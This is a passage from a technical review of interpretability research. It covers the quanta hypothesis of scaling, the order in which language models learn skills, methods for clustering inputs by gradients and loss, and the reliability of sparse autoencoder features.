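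### Perhaps nothing discrete lies underneath

The main objection to the hypothesis is that learning may be gradual. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than one in which most tokens depend on many hidden steps. In his talk, Michaud said it was "kind of complicated" whether the hypothesis describes language modelling.

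A power law alone doesn't show that learning is discrete, because theories also predict one when a network gradually approximates a smooth function on data that varies in only a few underlying ways. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives both kinds of learning from one model based on percolation theory, the physics of how clusters form and connect. In this model, a natural dataset consists mostly of either one low-dimensional surface, which favours smooth approximation, or separate clusters that behave like quanta and whose sizes follow a power law. If this is correct, learning could be discrete for some kinds of data and smooth for others.

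Sudden improvement on a task doesn't settle whether the model has learned a discrete skill. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row, and success on each step rises smoothly from 50% to 90% to 99%. Success on the whole task then goes from 0.1% to 35% to 90%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), a mathematical treatment of the multitask sparse parity problem, cites work that found this effect. The effect doesn't explain sharp drops in loss on single tokens, however, because the loss on one token already reflects partial progress.

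Experiments on small networks suggest that a jump in performance can hide gradual learning inside the network. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly built up internal features that did not visibly improve their performance, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Such a skill looks discrete in the model's output, but the parts that produce it develop gradually, so the jump doesn't mark when the unit formed.

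Other follow-ups keep the discrete skills but change the account of how models learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which some skills begin to improve only after others have been learned. This model predicts equal exponents for parameters and steps, which seems closer to published results, but it also fails in some cases.

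Michaud and colleagues also say that treating quanta as independent was a simplification, and that a graph of dependencies might be more realistic. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, develop the theory in this direction. They show that, under gradient descent, the time a network takes to acquire a quantum q is approximately

T(q) ∝ κ(q) / p(q)

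Here p(q), the demand, is the share of samples that need q, and κ(q), the conditional complexity, is how hard q is to learn given what the network has already learned. If 2% of samples need quantum A and its complexity is 1, its learning time, κ/p, is 1/0.02 = 50. If 10% need B but its complexity is 20, its time is 200, so the network learns A first although B is five times as common. If learning A reduces B's complexity to 2, B's time falls to 20. For example, x⁸ is much easier to compute for a network that can already square a number.

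To test this, the researchers again used parity tasks, some of them built from others. On 64 independent tasks, the total loss fell about 23 times more gradually than the loss on a typical single task. On 32 tasks that each combined a private parity with a shared one, the theory predicts that the loss falls in steps. The answer is 0 only if both parities are 1, so a network that knows just the private parity can be sure of the answer when that parity is 0 but must guess when it is 1. Its average loss should then be exactly half a bit. The loss on one task did pause near half a bit, then dropped again when the network learned the shared parity. The researchers could see the discrete parts of this single polygenic task because they knew where to look for them.

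The order of learning depended on the mixture of training data. When the compound tasks were only slightly more common than the tasks they were built on, networks learned the simpler ones first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the compound tasks first, apparently by a direct route. This fits the idea that usefulness determines the order, but it also means that networks trained on the same set of tasks can learn different units. A network that builds on simpler skills would need a different circuit diagram from one that learns a shortcut for each task.

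Minniti and colleagues also went beyond parity and studied a small transformer that learned to write numbers such as 346 in English words. From its training history they recovered 13 candidate quanta, which they used to build a separate model with about a third as many parameters. This model predicted the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. The candidates appeared in distinct waves during training, although the method wasn't set up to look for steps. But the method requires each candidate to be either used or not used on a given prediction, so the results can't show that use is really all or nothing. The researchers haven't tried the method on natural text or large language models, and they leave open whether complex skills develop gradually in those settings.

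Researchers still use the hypothesis in the meantime, though neither of the two papers described here tests whether the skills exist. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that a more expressive architecture scales better because it can learn more of the discrete tasks within the same budget. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to models trained on the same text several times. Repeating a corpus adds no new examples of rare skills, so both the amount of unique text and the model's size limit how many skills it can learn.

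### The order in which designed tasks emerge

The second claim, that the quanta have a natural order, is easier to study than the first. Nobody can yet list the quanta of language, but researchers can list tasks and see when models learn them. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with 91 tasks, using checkpoints saved while training several families of language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It proposes the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that skills emerge in a stable order across models, with composite skills after their components.

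Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites, which chain simple operations, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed threshold, such as 80%. Every model learned early to copy strings and to answer simple questions about who a pronoun refers to. Changing upper and lower case came next, followed by word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder reasoning and most composites.

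Liu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two orders for each pair of models. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the models came from different developers and were trained on different data. The paper lists nine models but reports 45 pairs, which is the number ten models make. Its correlation table includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, and excluding it only raises the average to 0.82.

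The choice of threshold matters far more. The researchers also tried a relative threshold, under which a task emerges when a model reaches a given fraction of its own best accuracy on it. For the nine models, the results were:

| Definition of emergence | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
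| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues have a reasonable explanation. A weak model that never gets above 10% on a task reaches half of its best score at 5%, perhaps very early and without being able to do the task, while a strong model reaches half of its best at 50%, perhaps much later. They suggest that a fixed threshold marks when a computation starts to work, plausibly when a circuit for the task forms, but they didn't look for such circuits. Fixed thresholds may also inflate the agreement. Tasks a model hasn't learned by the end of the period all tie for last place, so tasks too hard for every model count as agreement about the order.

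The finding is still useful evidence that human-defined tasks aren't arbitrary with respect to training. A task such as uppercasing a word has a fairly stable place in the order across models, so the label corresponds to something different networks share. But a stable order doesn't require discrete units. If models improved gradually on everything and some tasks were harder than others, they would pass 80% in much the same order. Recording only when a model passes a threshold reduces any learning curve, even a smooth one, to a single moment. The researchers also didn't measure how often each task is useful in the training data, so the results don't test whether frequency determines the order.

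Liu and colleagues say that their dependencies describe how they designed the tasks, and that the simple tasks may not be a model's true minimal units. The results for composite tasks give some reason to think they aren't. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three, all involving the first-letter task, it emerged before both. A model that solved a composite by carrying out its components in sequence could hardly learn the composite before either component. In those 22 cases, either the model had a direct route to the answer, which Apoorv Khandelwal and Ellie Pavlick have found in some models, or the component's test was harder for reasons unrelated to the skill, such as the format of the question.

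In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues represented each task by a model's average activation when it answers correctly, then predicted each composite's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activations. The predictions were fairly good, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. When they allowed only simple tasks as predictors, the average R² across the models fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, but the typical error in predicted accuracy more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.24. Simple tasks therefore predict when a composite starts to improve much better than they predict how well the model does it. Composites seem to share some difficulty that their components lack, perhaps chaining two operations together, and no task on the list tests that skill by itself.

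## Grouping inputs by gradients, losses and activations

People wrote all 91 tasks in the study by Liu and colleagues, so the study couldn't reveal a skill that nobody had thought of. Researchers looking for such skills can sort inputs by what happens inside the network. They describe each input with a list of numbers from the network, measure how similar the lists are, and group the inputs with a clustering algorithm. They read the examples in a group and try to name what they have in common only after the algorithm has formed the groups. Rai and colleagues sorted prompts in much this way, but they began with datasets written for particular tasks. Most of the methods below can start from ordinary text, and they differ mainly in whether they compare gradients, losses or activations.

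### Tokens with similar gradients

If a model predicts two tokens with the same parts, the gradients of the loss on those tokens should be similar for those parts, and close to zero for parts that neither token uses. Michaud and colleagues based Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG) on this idea:

1. For each token, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters in the attention and MLP layers.
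2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. For each pair of tokens, take the cosine similarity c of the two gradients and convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which lies between 0 and 1.
4. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the tokens as a web of points, with stronger links between more similar tokens, and cuts the web into a chosen number of groups where the links between groups are weak.

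Two gradients at an angle of 60 degrees have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and an angular similarity of 2/3. Two tokens with perpendicular gradients have an angular similarity of 1/2, even though their cosine similarity is 0.

Comparing every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation, so Michaud and colleagues used only 10,000 tokens and the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They kept only tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 90%, because if the model can't predict a token, it has no mechanism for predicting it that the method could find. They also suspected that easy tokens were more likely to depend on a single quantum.

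With 400 clusters, many but not all made sense. One contained continuations of number sequences, where the right answer was a different number each time. The researchers also ran QDG on a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", another contained the comma after openings such as "All of a sudden", and a third contained nouns that the story had already mentioned.

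In most of the clusters from the Pythia model, however, every prediction had the same correct token. Michaud and colleagues read through the clusters and judged that the tokens usually belonged together for a better reason than having the same output. The shared output could still have influenced the clustering, because gradients are computed backward from the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct token. Two predictions with the same correct token therefore start with similar error signals, which affect the gradients in the late layers regardless of how the model arrived at its answer. The researchers left out the gradients of the unembedding, but the error signal still passes through it.

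Induction would have been a good test of whether QDG groups tokens by mechanism or by output, because the inputs it handles can have any output. Michaud and colleagues removed tokens that the model could predict by induction, which continues a sequence from earlier in the text, partly because such tokens are very common and partly because QDG had trouble grouping them in early experiments. Induction is one of the best understood mechanisms in language models. If QDG can't group the tokens that depend on it, gradient similarity may reflect what the model outputs more than how the model computes it.

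If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should also follow the power law in the quanta hypothesis. The scaling exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot of cluster size against rank, so a cluster ten times further down the ranking should be about 12 times smaller. The researchers measured a slope of −1.24, which corresponds to a cluster about 17 times smaller. They estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2 and concluded that the result was compatible with the theory.

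A test with a known answer suggests the uncertainty is larger. Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the true slope to −1.4, and measured about −1.1. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different subtasks, so they did contain information about the subtasks, but the cluster sizes were wrong. If QDG also makes the slope too shallow in language models, the true slope is steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction. The measurement is too imprecise to count for or against the hypothesis.

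### Inputs with similar loss histories

Losses take much less space to store than gradients. If a model learns a skill at a certain point in training, the loss on every input that needs the skill should fall at about the same time. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a synthetic reasoning task called LEGO. Each prompt defines five variables in scrambled order, each either given directly or defined from another. For example, r might be 1, y the opposite of r, and b the opposite of y. Finding b takes three steps, so a prompt that asks for b belongs to skill 3.

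The researchers trained a model ten times with different random mixtures of the five skills. In each run they recorded the loss on 500 test prompts at 120 checkpoints, which gave every prompt a list of 1,200 losses. Sorting these lists into five groups with k-means recovered the right skill for 61.0% of the prompts. Clustering on embeddings, which are vectors that represent the text of each prompt, did much worse. Embeddings from the trained model reached 38.4%, and three other kinds reached about 25%, little better than guessing. This makes sense because LEGO prompts look much the same whatever the skill.

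Loss histories can only separate skills that a model learns at different times or speeds. In another LEGO experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on an uneven random mixture of the skills. The models learned skill 1, but on the other four their average loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from guessing between 0 and 1. Four skills that a model hasn't learned have nearly identical loss curves, which may be one reason the method misplaced 39% of the prompts.

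In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested whether familiar ways of sorting data produced an informative pattern of links between skills. They drew a link from one skill to another if training on both taught the second with no more data than training on the second alone. When they sorted a set of instructions by verb, such as "list" or "edit", 97.4% of the possible links were present, so training on almost any type of instruction helped with almost every other. When they sorted legal texts by source, only 3.9% of the links were present. Neither way of sorting is much use for describing how the model learns. Task categories in a third dataset were more informative, with 42.7% of the links present.

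### Splitting the loss on a single token

The loss on a token is a single number, so if predicting the token takes two skills, its loss over training combines the effects of learning both. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses this with POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation), which splits each change in loss into contributions from different directions in parameter space.

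Between two checkpoints, training moves the parameters from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. This move is a sum of smaller moves along perpendicular directions. For a direction b of length 1, the contribution to the loss on token x is approximately

POLCA(x, b, t) ≈ [b · ∇L(x, θₜ)] × [b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)] + a correction for curvature

The first bracket is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far training moved along b. In their experiments, the correction made little difference.

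Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along direction 1 and +0.5 along direction 2, and training moves the parameters 0.1 along the first and 0.2 along the second. The contributions to the change in loss are −0.2 and +0.1. The total loss falls by only 0.1, although the movement along direction 1 lowers it by 0.2. Adding up these contributions across checkpoints gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster these curves one direction at a time, so a token can belong to several groups.

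They chose directions along which the loss curves most sharply and discarded those along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, they also set aside the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average nearly half of all tokens.

The main test was the addition of three-digit numbers. In 347 + 285 = 632, the tens digit depends on a carry, because 7 + 5 is more than 9. Clustering on the whole loss separated the digit positions but didn't pick out carrying. In its best cluster, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, close to what a random selection of tens and hundreds digits would contain. In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3% did. That cluster held 74% of all the carry tokens, excluding tokens the algorithm treated as outliers.

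This comparison favors POLCA because the researchers used the known carry labels to pick its best cluster from as many as 50 directions, whereas the whole loss gave them only one set of clusters to pick from. Even random directions produced a cluster with 90.2% carries, so choosing the directions carefully adds less than the headline figures suggest. But having more sets of clusters to pick from doesn't explain the whole difference, since splitting the loss by 50 individual parameters reached only 79.2%.

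The choice of directions mattered more for finding late changes in learning. The sharpest change came after the whole loss had levelled off in 35.5% of clusters with the chosen directions, 3.1% with random directions, and none with the whole loss.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a small model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with a simple grammatical label, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clustering on the whole loss revealed only one fairly simple skill, completing nouns that span several tokens. But the labelling procedure uses only the predicted token and the three before it, mostly their parts of speech, so it would miss a skill that depends on meaning or on words further back.

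So far the method has worked only on small models. It needs many saved checkpoints, and finding the directions is expensive for large networks.

### Circuits for groups that nobody designed

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) went beyond clustering tokens by also identifying which parts of the network handle each cluster. It clustered tokens that the small model Pythia-70M predicted confidently, using several kinds of measurement: activations, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, estimates of each part's effect on the answer, and gradients. To cluster 100,000 tokens by gradient, it compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection and replaced spectral clustering with k-means, which takes less compute.

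They then searched for a circuit of SAE features for each cluster. The clusters had no corrupted prompts, since nobody designed them as tasks, so the researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the probability of the right token. They averaged these estimates over each cluster and kept the features with the largest effects. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone writing a dataset. The circuits included features for sequence continuation and induction, two behaviours that other researchers had already studied with hand-made data.

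The circuits also showed a weakness in the clusters, which is that one cluster can combine several mechanisms. In one cluster, the model had to predict "to" before a verb. Its circuit contained two partly separate routes, although a single rule seemed to cover all the examples. One route detects words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other detects an object before "to", as in "They asked us to". A cluster of number sequences was also mixed. Some of its features increment many kinds of numbers and letters, while others respond only to narrow patterns, such as a 3 that appeared earlier after the same word.

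A group formed from internal measurements can therefore contain several mechanisms, just as a human task can. Running a circuit search on each cluster can reveal the mixture, but only if someone examines the circuit. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on four grammar tasks they had chosen, and they describe evaluating the discovered clusters and their circuits as an important open problem.

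### Sentences and whole answers

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) grouped sentences rather than tokens. For each of nine "thinking" models, they collected about 430,000 sentences from the model's reasoning on questions from a broad exam-style benchmark, and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. They then trained an SAE with only 5 to 50 features on these averages. Ordinary SAEs have thousands of features or more. At most three features could be active on a sentence, and the strongest one served as its category.

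Another language model read 200 sentences from each group and wrote a title and description for each group. One model's ten categories included arithmetic, algebraic manipulation, defining symbols and announcing the answer. They also included "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which looks more like a topic than a kind of reasoning step and presumably reflects law questions in the benchmark. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their categories lean towards mathematics.

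Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, grouped different answers to the same question. They drew 500 answers from the model Qwen3-8B for each of 300 ambiguous questions and described each answer in two ways. An embedding captured its meaning. A second vector recorded how much each sparse feature at each position in the question raised or lowered the scores of the answer's tokens, averaged over the answer. The clustering then minimises

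H + β [γ · D(meaning) + (1 − γ) · D(mechanism)]

Under each description, D measures how far the answers in a group lie from the group's centre. H is the entropy of the group sizes, which rises as the answers spread over more groups. The setting β controls how much the algorithm gains from splitting a group, and γ sets the balance between meaning and mechanism. Dividing all the answers into two halves adds 0.69 to H, so with β = 1 the split has to reduce the weighted distances by more than 0.69.

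For the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", the algorithm found three groups of answers at a low value of β. Answers in one group named a solo artist and put the song title in bold, those in another described a band and its members, and those in the third named a solo artist with plain formatting. The model made up many different singers, and the groups didn't follow their names. Raising β split the answers into five groups and then nine, mostly by subdividing the original three.

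This is interesting because someone studying the task of naming the singer would probably have sorted the answers by name. But the method may favour style, because most words in such an answer belong to the sentence around the name, and the second vector averages over all of them. The two distances also have very different scales: with a single group, D(meaning) was about 0.26 and D(mechanism) about 19. At β = 1 and γ = 0.5, removing every difference in meaning would lower the objective by only 0.13, while an even split raises it by 0.69. So this setting relies almost entirely on mechanism, although it appears to weigh both descriptions equally.

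### One group for each input

QDG, the clustering by loss history in Skill-It, and the clustering by Marks and colleagues all put each input in exactly one group. For QDG, this means assuming one quantum per token, an assumption that Michaud and colleagues doubt.

When this assumption fails, the clusters can be misleading. Suppose one token depends on skill A, another on skill B, and a third equally on both, and the gradients for the two skills are perpendicular. The third token's gradient then lies at 45 degrees to each of the others and has an angular similarity of 0.75 with both. A clustering algorithm has to put this token with A, put it with B, or create a new group for the combination, and none of these choices records that the token uses both skills. If most tokens are mixtures, many of the groups may be common combinations of skills, and their sizes would then show how often combinations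 occur rather than how often the model uses each skill.

POLCA avoids this by clustering each direction separately, but it assumes that a skill corresponds to one straight direction in parameter space. Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that a direction could mix several concepts in superposition. The small SAEs of Venhoff and colleagues allow three active features per sentence, but each sentence is labeled with only the strongest, so it again belongs to a single group.

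### How many groups

Each of these methods requires a human to decide how finely to divide the inputs. Michaud and colleagues didn't know how many clusters to expect, so they measured the slope across many settings. Chen and colleagues set the number to five, the true number of LEGO skills, but a researcher working on unlabelled text wouldn't know the true number. Marks and colleagues chose the number that produced the most clusters containing more than one context.

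In two of the methods, researchers influence the number of groups through other settings instead of choosing it directly. POLCA's clustering algorithm determines the number after researchers set a minimum group size. Kangaslahti and colleagues picked the settings that worked best on addition, where they knew the answer, and scaled them for English. In Cho and colleagues' method, the number of groups depends on β.

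Venhoff and colleagues tried ten dictionary sizes at six layers of each model. They scored each result on whether a language model could sort sentences using the category descriptions, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories seemed. The score rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20, so they chose between 5 and 15 categories for each model. This is a sensible way to get a short list, but the number of categories at which the descriptions stop improving need not match the number of distinctions the model makes.

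A model may not have a single correct number of skills. The nested groups of answers about the song suggest that a model's computations can differ in broad ways and then in finer ways within those. If so, the number of skills depends on how large a difference must be to separate one skill from another.

### Checking groups without a right answer

| Method | What it groups | Test against known groups | Other evidence |
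|---|---|---|---|
| QDG | Tokens | Parity subtasks: measured slope −1.1, true slope −1.4 | People read the clusters |
| Loss histories | Prompts | LEGO skills: 61.0% correct | None |
| POLCA | Tokens, once per direction | Addition: best cluster 97.3% carries | Grammatical labels for English clusters |
| Circuits for clusters | Tokens | None | People read the circuits, which include known behaviours |
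| Small SAEs | Sentences | None | Human labels, repeated training, steering |
| Meaning and mechanism | Answers to one question | None | Steering |

The tests with known groups all use synthetic tasks. Of the tests here, only these can show that a grouping is wrong, but their "right" groups are human categories. In LEGO, finding the fourth variable builds directly on finding the third. Yet Chen and colleagues found that training on skills 3 and 4 together helped with skill 4 no more than training on skill 4 alone, while adding skill 2 did help. If the model doesn't divide the task into the five steps the task's designers intended, some of the 39% "errors" may reflect a real difference between the model's skills and those steps. Researchers can't tell from a low score whether the method grouped inputs badly or the human categories don't match the model's skills.

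People most often check groups of natural text by reading them. This is also the weakest check, because people are good at finding something that a set of examples has in common. Venhoff and colleagues tested their labels by asking a person to name 15 categories without seeing the language model's titles. Eight names matched, six matched partly and one didn't. Where the names differed, the person had usually named the subject, such as calculating physical properties, while the language model had named a reasoning step, such as applying known formulas. Both descriptions may fit the sentences, and the language model named reasoning steps partly because the researchers had asked it to identify what the sentences do in the reasoning process.

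Retraining can test whether a grouping depends on chance. Venhoff and colleagues trained the same small SAE five times from different random starting points. On average, 93.3% of the features in one run matched a feature in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. But they also report that the features within a single small SAE usually point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities near 1. If that is true of the SAE they retrained, a feature could pass the 0.7 threshold when paired with almost any other, so a match would be weak evidence that two runs learned the same feature.

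Steering gives better evidence because it tests whether the groups matter to the model's behaviour. For each category, Venhoff and colleagues trained a vector that pushes an ordinary model, one not trained in long reasoning, towards that kind of step. The ordinary model then solved mathematics problems. Wherever the thinking model would have chosen a different next token, the researchers used its activations to select a category and steered the ordinary model with that category's vector. For two thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the ordinary and thinking models. Choosing the category at random closed 20–28%.

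So the categories contain information that the ordinary model can use. But no control used vectors trained on a different division of the sentences, such as one based on subject or one written by people, so the result doesn't show that these boundaries are the right ones. For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the same procedure closed only about 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues think those models learned new mechanisms, but concede that the cause may instead be how they trained the vectors.

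Cho and colleagues took the most central answer in each group, found the 5 or 10 features of the question that affected it most, and strengthened or weakened them. If the group shares a mechanism, this should also raise or lower the scores of its other answers. Across nine settings, the correlation between steering strength and the change in scores was 0.21 to 0.39. It was close to zero or negative for groups formed by meaning alone, and 0.12 to 0.23 when they steered with a randomly chosen answer from the same group instead of the central one. This modest but consistent effect supports using mechanism to group answers. The comparison can't show whether adding meaning helped, because it has no groups formed by mechanism alone.

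## Sparse dictionary features as candidate units

Grouping inputs doesn't show which parts of a network handle each group. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides up the network instead, breaking its activations into features without anyone having to name a task first. Marks and colleagues used such features as the nodes of circuits, as did Li and Subramani. How good that choice was depends on whether the features belong to the network or are products of the SAE.

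### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers save a model's activations at one place, often the residual stream at one layer, while the model reads a large amount of text. They then train the SAE to reproduce those activations. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a list of feature strengths, f. The function σ sets many strengths to zero and allows none to be negative. Each feature also has a fixed direction, which is one column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant vector to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

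loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first part is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on using many features, traditionally the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. Every column of W_dec has length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. A newer type, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation and needs no penalty.

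In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, but on average only 35 to 44 were active at once.

### Why features looked like a network's own vocabulary

If a network stores many properties in superposition, with only a few present at a time, a sparse dictionary seems the right tool for recovering them. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features and proposed these as better units than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. It reported features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium and immunology, which responded to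 names in many languages and to images.

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model, and perhaps even to check that the model would never lie. Such a list would have to be what Leask and colleagues call canonical, meaning unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They and others have found problems with all three conditions.

### Splitting and absorption

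Anthropic's researchers found an SAE feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three features instead, for the letters, the digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for tokens starting with "l" and with "L" in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. They point out that either one feature or two might be more useful, depending on the purpose.

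Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified, is more serious because a feature keeps its apparent meaning but fails to activate in some cases that fit it. They asked the model for the first letter of various words and trained a linear classifier to detect each letter from the model's activations. One SAE feature seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short", which the classifier correctly classified. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of the S signal. Ablating this feature damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of it that pointed towards "starts with S".

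The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and the word "short" has a strength of 1 in each. An SAE with a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength, and so a penalty, of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setting like this, where one property always accompanies another.

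They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

The model can still name the first letter of "short", so the exception comes from the SAE and is not evidence of how the model groups words. Treating this feature as the model's own category of S-words would wrongly exclude "short".

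Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by training nested dictionaries together. The first features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, so they can't leave some of their cases to more specific features. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) describe the reductions in splitting and absorption as substantial but say that features still vary between training runs. They distilled a core of 197 features from a dictionary of about 65,000 over seven rounds of training. But each round froze the previous core's encoder weights, so a feature's survival is weaker evidence than independent rediscovery would be.

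### Features made of other features

Leask and colleagues give an example of how a larger dictionary can be less atomic than a smaller one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and it uses two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it uses only one for a blue square, and the sparsity penalty favours it.

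"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method called SAE stitching. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 features with no counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one for "make sure". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Features that resembled one in the smaller SAE tended to make reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

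They then tested whether the features of a large SAE were atomic by training a second SAE on them. This "meta-SAE" treated the 49,152 feature directions as its data and had to rebuild each one from a dictionary of 2,304. It used about four of its own features for each and explained 55% of the variance. The results were often easy to interpret:

- "Albert Einstein" broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.
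- "Android" broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The parts account for little more than half the variance, so "Einstein" isn't simply their sum. The overlap between directions also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from those parts. The component for words starting with E looks like absorption, in which a feature for a particular word also carries spelling information. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that features are indivisible. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

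### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two SAEs trained on the same data learn the same features. They trained both SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They then paired features across the SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

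The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated.

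In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Features were more reproducible here than in Paulo and Belrose's study, perhaps partly because the test compared only decoder directions and the dictionaries were half the size.

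Removing a set of stable features also hurt both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often.

Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, one person can describe a position on a map using north and east, and another using north-east and south-east. To show that this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but each feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

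Automatic descriptions of features from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still score well, but few of those features reappeared between runs. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something in the network than a convincing description is.

Even matching features across dictionaries by cosine similarity may not be enough, because similar directions can have different effects on the model's later computation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output when ablated. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

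### The atomic theory of features

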